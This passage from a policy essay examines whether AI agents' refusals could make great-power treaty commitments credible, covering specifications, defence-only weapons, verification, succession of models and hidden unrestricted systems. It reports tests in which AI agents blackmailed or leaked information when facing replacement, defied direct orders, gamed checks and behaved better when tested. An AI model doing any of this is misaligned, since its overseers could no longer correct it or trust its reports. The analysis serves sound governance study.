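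Patell and Guest think that writing a principle of obeying the treaty into a model's specification would send a useful signal even if officials could easily get round it. The government could make that harder by changing the specification only through a public process, auditing any models that had the principle removed, and limiting who could use those models. An official who wanted an unrestricted model would then have to act openly or involve more people in a secret. These obstacles are small tying-hands costs, which a government bears only if it tries to break its commitment. Money spent on making models follow their specifications would reassure a rival much less, since developers want models to do that anyway.

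"Respect sovereignty" is also a much vaguer instruction than a treaty article. It doesn't specify whether a model should help with espionage, economic sanctions or a broadcast aimed at another country's voters. The main benefit to a follower may be the early warning it gets if the leader deletes the principle from a public document.

### Weapons that work only in defence

Weapons could also be built with limits on their use. Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest also discuss geofencing, which limits where a weapon works. For example, an American Minuteman III missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, even if its target was within range.

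Rivals would need to be able to check that the weapons had these limits and that their owner couldn't remove them. The limited weapons would also have to make up most of the owner's arsenal. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock its shields, and a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest expect each side to argue for criteria that it secretly knows how to fool. A geofence is simpler because it depends only on the weapon's location, though an owner might still fake satellite navigation signals to give the weapon a false position.

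A defensive weapon can still threaten a rival. An interceptor that could stop every incoming missile would pass any test for an active shield, but it would also remove the follower's nuclear deterrent. The leader could then attack with a few ordinary weapons and use its shields to block the response. The parties would therefore also have to limit missile defences, as the ABM Treaty did. Patell and Guest point out that even imperfect shields could help if they made a first strike likely to fail and a defence likely to succeed.

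### Five things that must all be true

For an AI's refusal to hold a leader in stage three, five things must be true:

1. The leader needs its AI systems to exploit its lead.
2. Developers can make those systems refuse reliably.
3. Other states can verify that they will refuse.
4. The systems that replace them will refuse too.
5. The leader has no unrestricted system elsewhere.

The frightened follower in the earlier example put the chance that its rival would use a decisive advantage at 90 percent, and could safely wait only if that estimate fell to about 35 percent. For that, it would have to be about 60 percent sure that all five statements were true, or slightly more than 90 percent sure of each if they are independent.

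### Inventions that outlast the refusal

The leader may not need its AI when it acts. It could ask its systems for better sensors, stronger materials and faster interceptors, all for reasons the treaty allows, and then have its soldiers use the results. Patell and Guest note that a guarantee might therefore have to cover research too, which could stop AI from helping with much useful science.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a similar worry about business. An AI that knew every law and had the goal of "maximum profit legally" might find loopholes that no human could understand. A leader could likewise tell its agents to gain every advantage the treaty allowed.

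The parties could list forbidden kinds of research, such as work on defences against nuclear missiles, and agents could refuse to help with those, but the parties can only list what they foresee. For research they don't foresee, Patell and Guest suggest some openness. New American weapons derived from AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive some of the reporting on these programs, so that only a few members and staff of the relevant congressional committees learn the details. The United States could end those waivers for weapons derived from AI and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But the announcement might alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

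This is the strongest objection to relying on the AI's refusal, because the leader wouldn't have to cheat. The objection is weaker if the leader's armed forces need AI systems to operate the new weapons as well as design them, because a refusal would then still matter when the leader attacks.

### Do today's systems stay within their limits?

Tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi described in 2025 suggest that AI agents sometimes disobey their instructions. Agents built on several leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement by a newer version, or when their company changed direction in a way that altered their original goal. They often did so despite direct orders not to. Models have also broken clear prohibitions in their instructions when these conflicted with what they took to be their main goal.

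These tests don't show how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary work. But a treaty-following agent has to pursue a goal and stop at a limit, which these systems failed to do. It also has to stop when its own government is pressing it to continue.

*Superintelligence and Law* says that making agents follow their users' instructions is already difficult, and that making them treat the law as a duty is a "tall order". It adds that agents tend to game the measurements meant to check them. Legal knowledge is a smaller obstacle. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that AI-written arguments entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition for students, earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weak. Maas and Olasunkanmi still consider today's agents too brittle and unreliable for treaties, and base their proposal on more capable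 ones.

Small failure rates add up if the leader can keep asking. A system that refuses a forbidden request 999 times in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of complying at least once in 1,000 requests. But dominating a rival would take many forbidden steps. If the plan required 50, and auditors would notice more than ten attempts at any one, even a system that refused only 99 percent of the time would almost certainly block it, provided its failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who finds a wording that defeats the refusal can use it again. The leader could also divide the work among many agents, so that each saw only a harmless part.

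### Checking a system stronger than your own

A government that holds a model's weights can retrain it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes models refuse requests. The follower would therefore have to check the model both before deployment and during use.

Inspectors could compare the model running in a data centre with an approved copy. They could do this by checking a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that would change if anyone altered even one number in it. The secure processors proposed for AI chips might make the comparison without revealing the weights. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest connecting every agent to a certified server that would compare samples of the agent's legal judgments with those of a third party's agent.

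A matching fingerprint proves only that the leader is running the approved model, so the parties would still need to know how that model behaves under pressure. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the parties might not need to understand the model's reasoning and could instead test it until they agreed with its answers, much as people evaluate a human judge by the consistency of the rulings. But an AI system may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise.

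The follower would also be testing something more capable than anything it had built. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that large differences in ability make it easier for an AI to hide its intentions. It compares working out those intentions to predicting an animal's behaviour from its nerve cells, which biologists mostly can't do even for a worm with 302 of them. It suggests that several parties of similar ability could together build a much more powerful system just to judge whether each other's commitments were honest. That would be expensive, and they would have to build it while they were still roughly equal.

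### Passing the rule to the next system

AI systems already help build their successors, so a restrained system might help build an unrestrained one. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. One answer is for each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same restraints, including this rule. If the rule had a 95 percent chance of passing intact from one generation to the next, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. Ten generations might take a decade today, but perhaps less than a year once AI does most of the research.

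The harder it is to train an AI out of obeying a treaty rule, the more dangerous a mistake in that rule becomes. Developers may need to change an AI's goals if they turn out to be harmful, and they couldn't do so if the rule survived every attempt at retraining. Suppose the treaty forbade agents to interfere with another state's computers, and an AI system running on those computers got out of control. The agents best able to stop it might refuse. Patell and Guest add that the same technique could make malicious principles resistant to retraining.

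The parties could instead allow changes to the rule only when all of them sign. The leader couldn't remove the rule alone, and the parties could correct a mistake together. But each party could also veto urgent repairs, as it could with rules built into chips. Having the agents themselves enforce the rule on successors would be riskier still. Maas and Olasunkanmi observe that the agents might need such broad access to research networks that states would refuse, and that an AI with harmful goals could misuse that access.

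### Unrestricted systems elsewhere

A treaty that covered only the foreign ministry's agents would leave the leading state free to break it with the army's agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider covering every agent that a state deploys, or every agent that operates from its territory. The broadest version would need domestic laws binding private companies, and the leading state's legislature could repeal those laws.

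The leader could also keep a model from before the treaty, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If the follower was far enough behind, a model one generation old might be enough to overpower it.

A shortage of chips would slow a hidden system. Suppose designing a decisive weapon would take six months on all the leader's chips. If the leader could secretly use only 5 percent of them, the same work would take ten years, long enough for the others to discover the project or catch up. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and so would using restricted systems for whatever parts of the design work the treaty allowed.

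| Test | Treaty-following agents | Sovereignty in specifications | Active shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the thing? | The leader, unless the parties share custody of the weights | The developers, under the leader's law | The leader's armed forces |
| Does it keep its value to the leader? | Yes, and more so as the leader relies on AI | The principle itself is worth little to it | Only while shields make up most of its arsenal |
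| How long would substitution take? | Little time if the leader can retrain the model, longer if it has to build a new one | Little time | As long as it takes to build ordinary weapons |
| Who must act, and could the leader stop them? | Nobody, while the refusal holds | Officials and voters, who may not object | Nobody, unless the leader fools the sensors |
| Would others see a breach in time? | Only if they can check every large data centre | If the published text changes, but not if a secret model lacks the principle | If inspectors can examine the weapons, otherwise perhaps only when the leader uses them |

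Shared custody, with the weights kept encrypted in jointly held data centres, could let the leader use the model but not retrain or otherwise alter it. The custodians could then block requests that plainly broke the treaty, and the model's own refusal would matter mainly for requests whose purpose they couldn't see, such as those involving the leader's military secrets. A follower would have to rely on the model's judgment most in these cases, which would also be the hardest for it to check.
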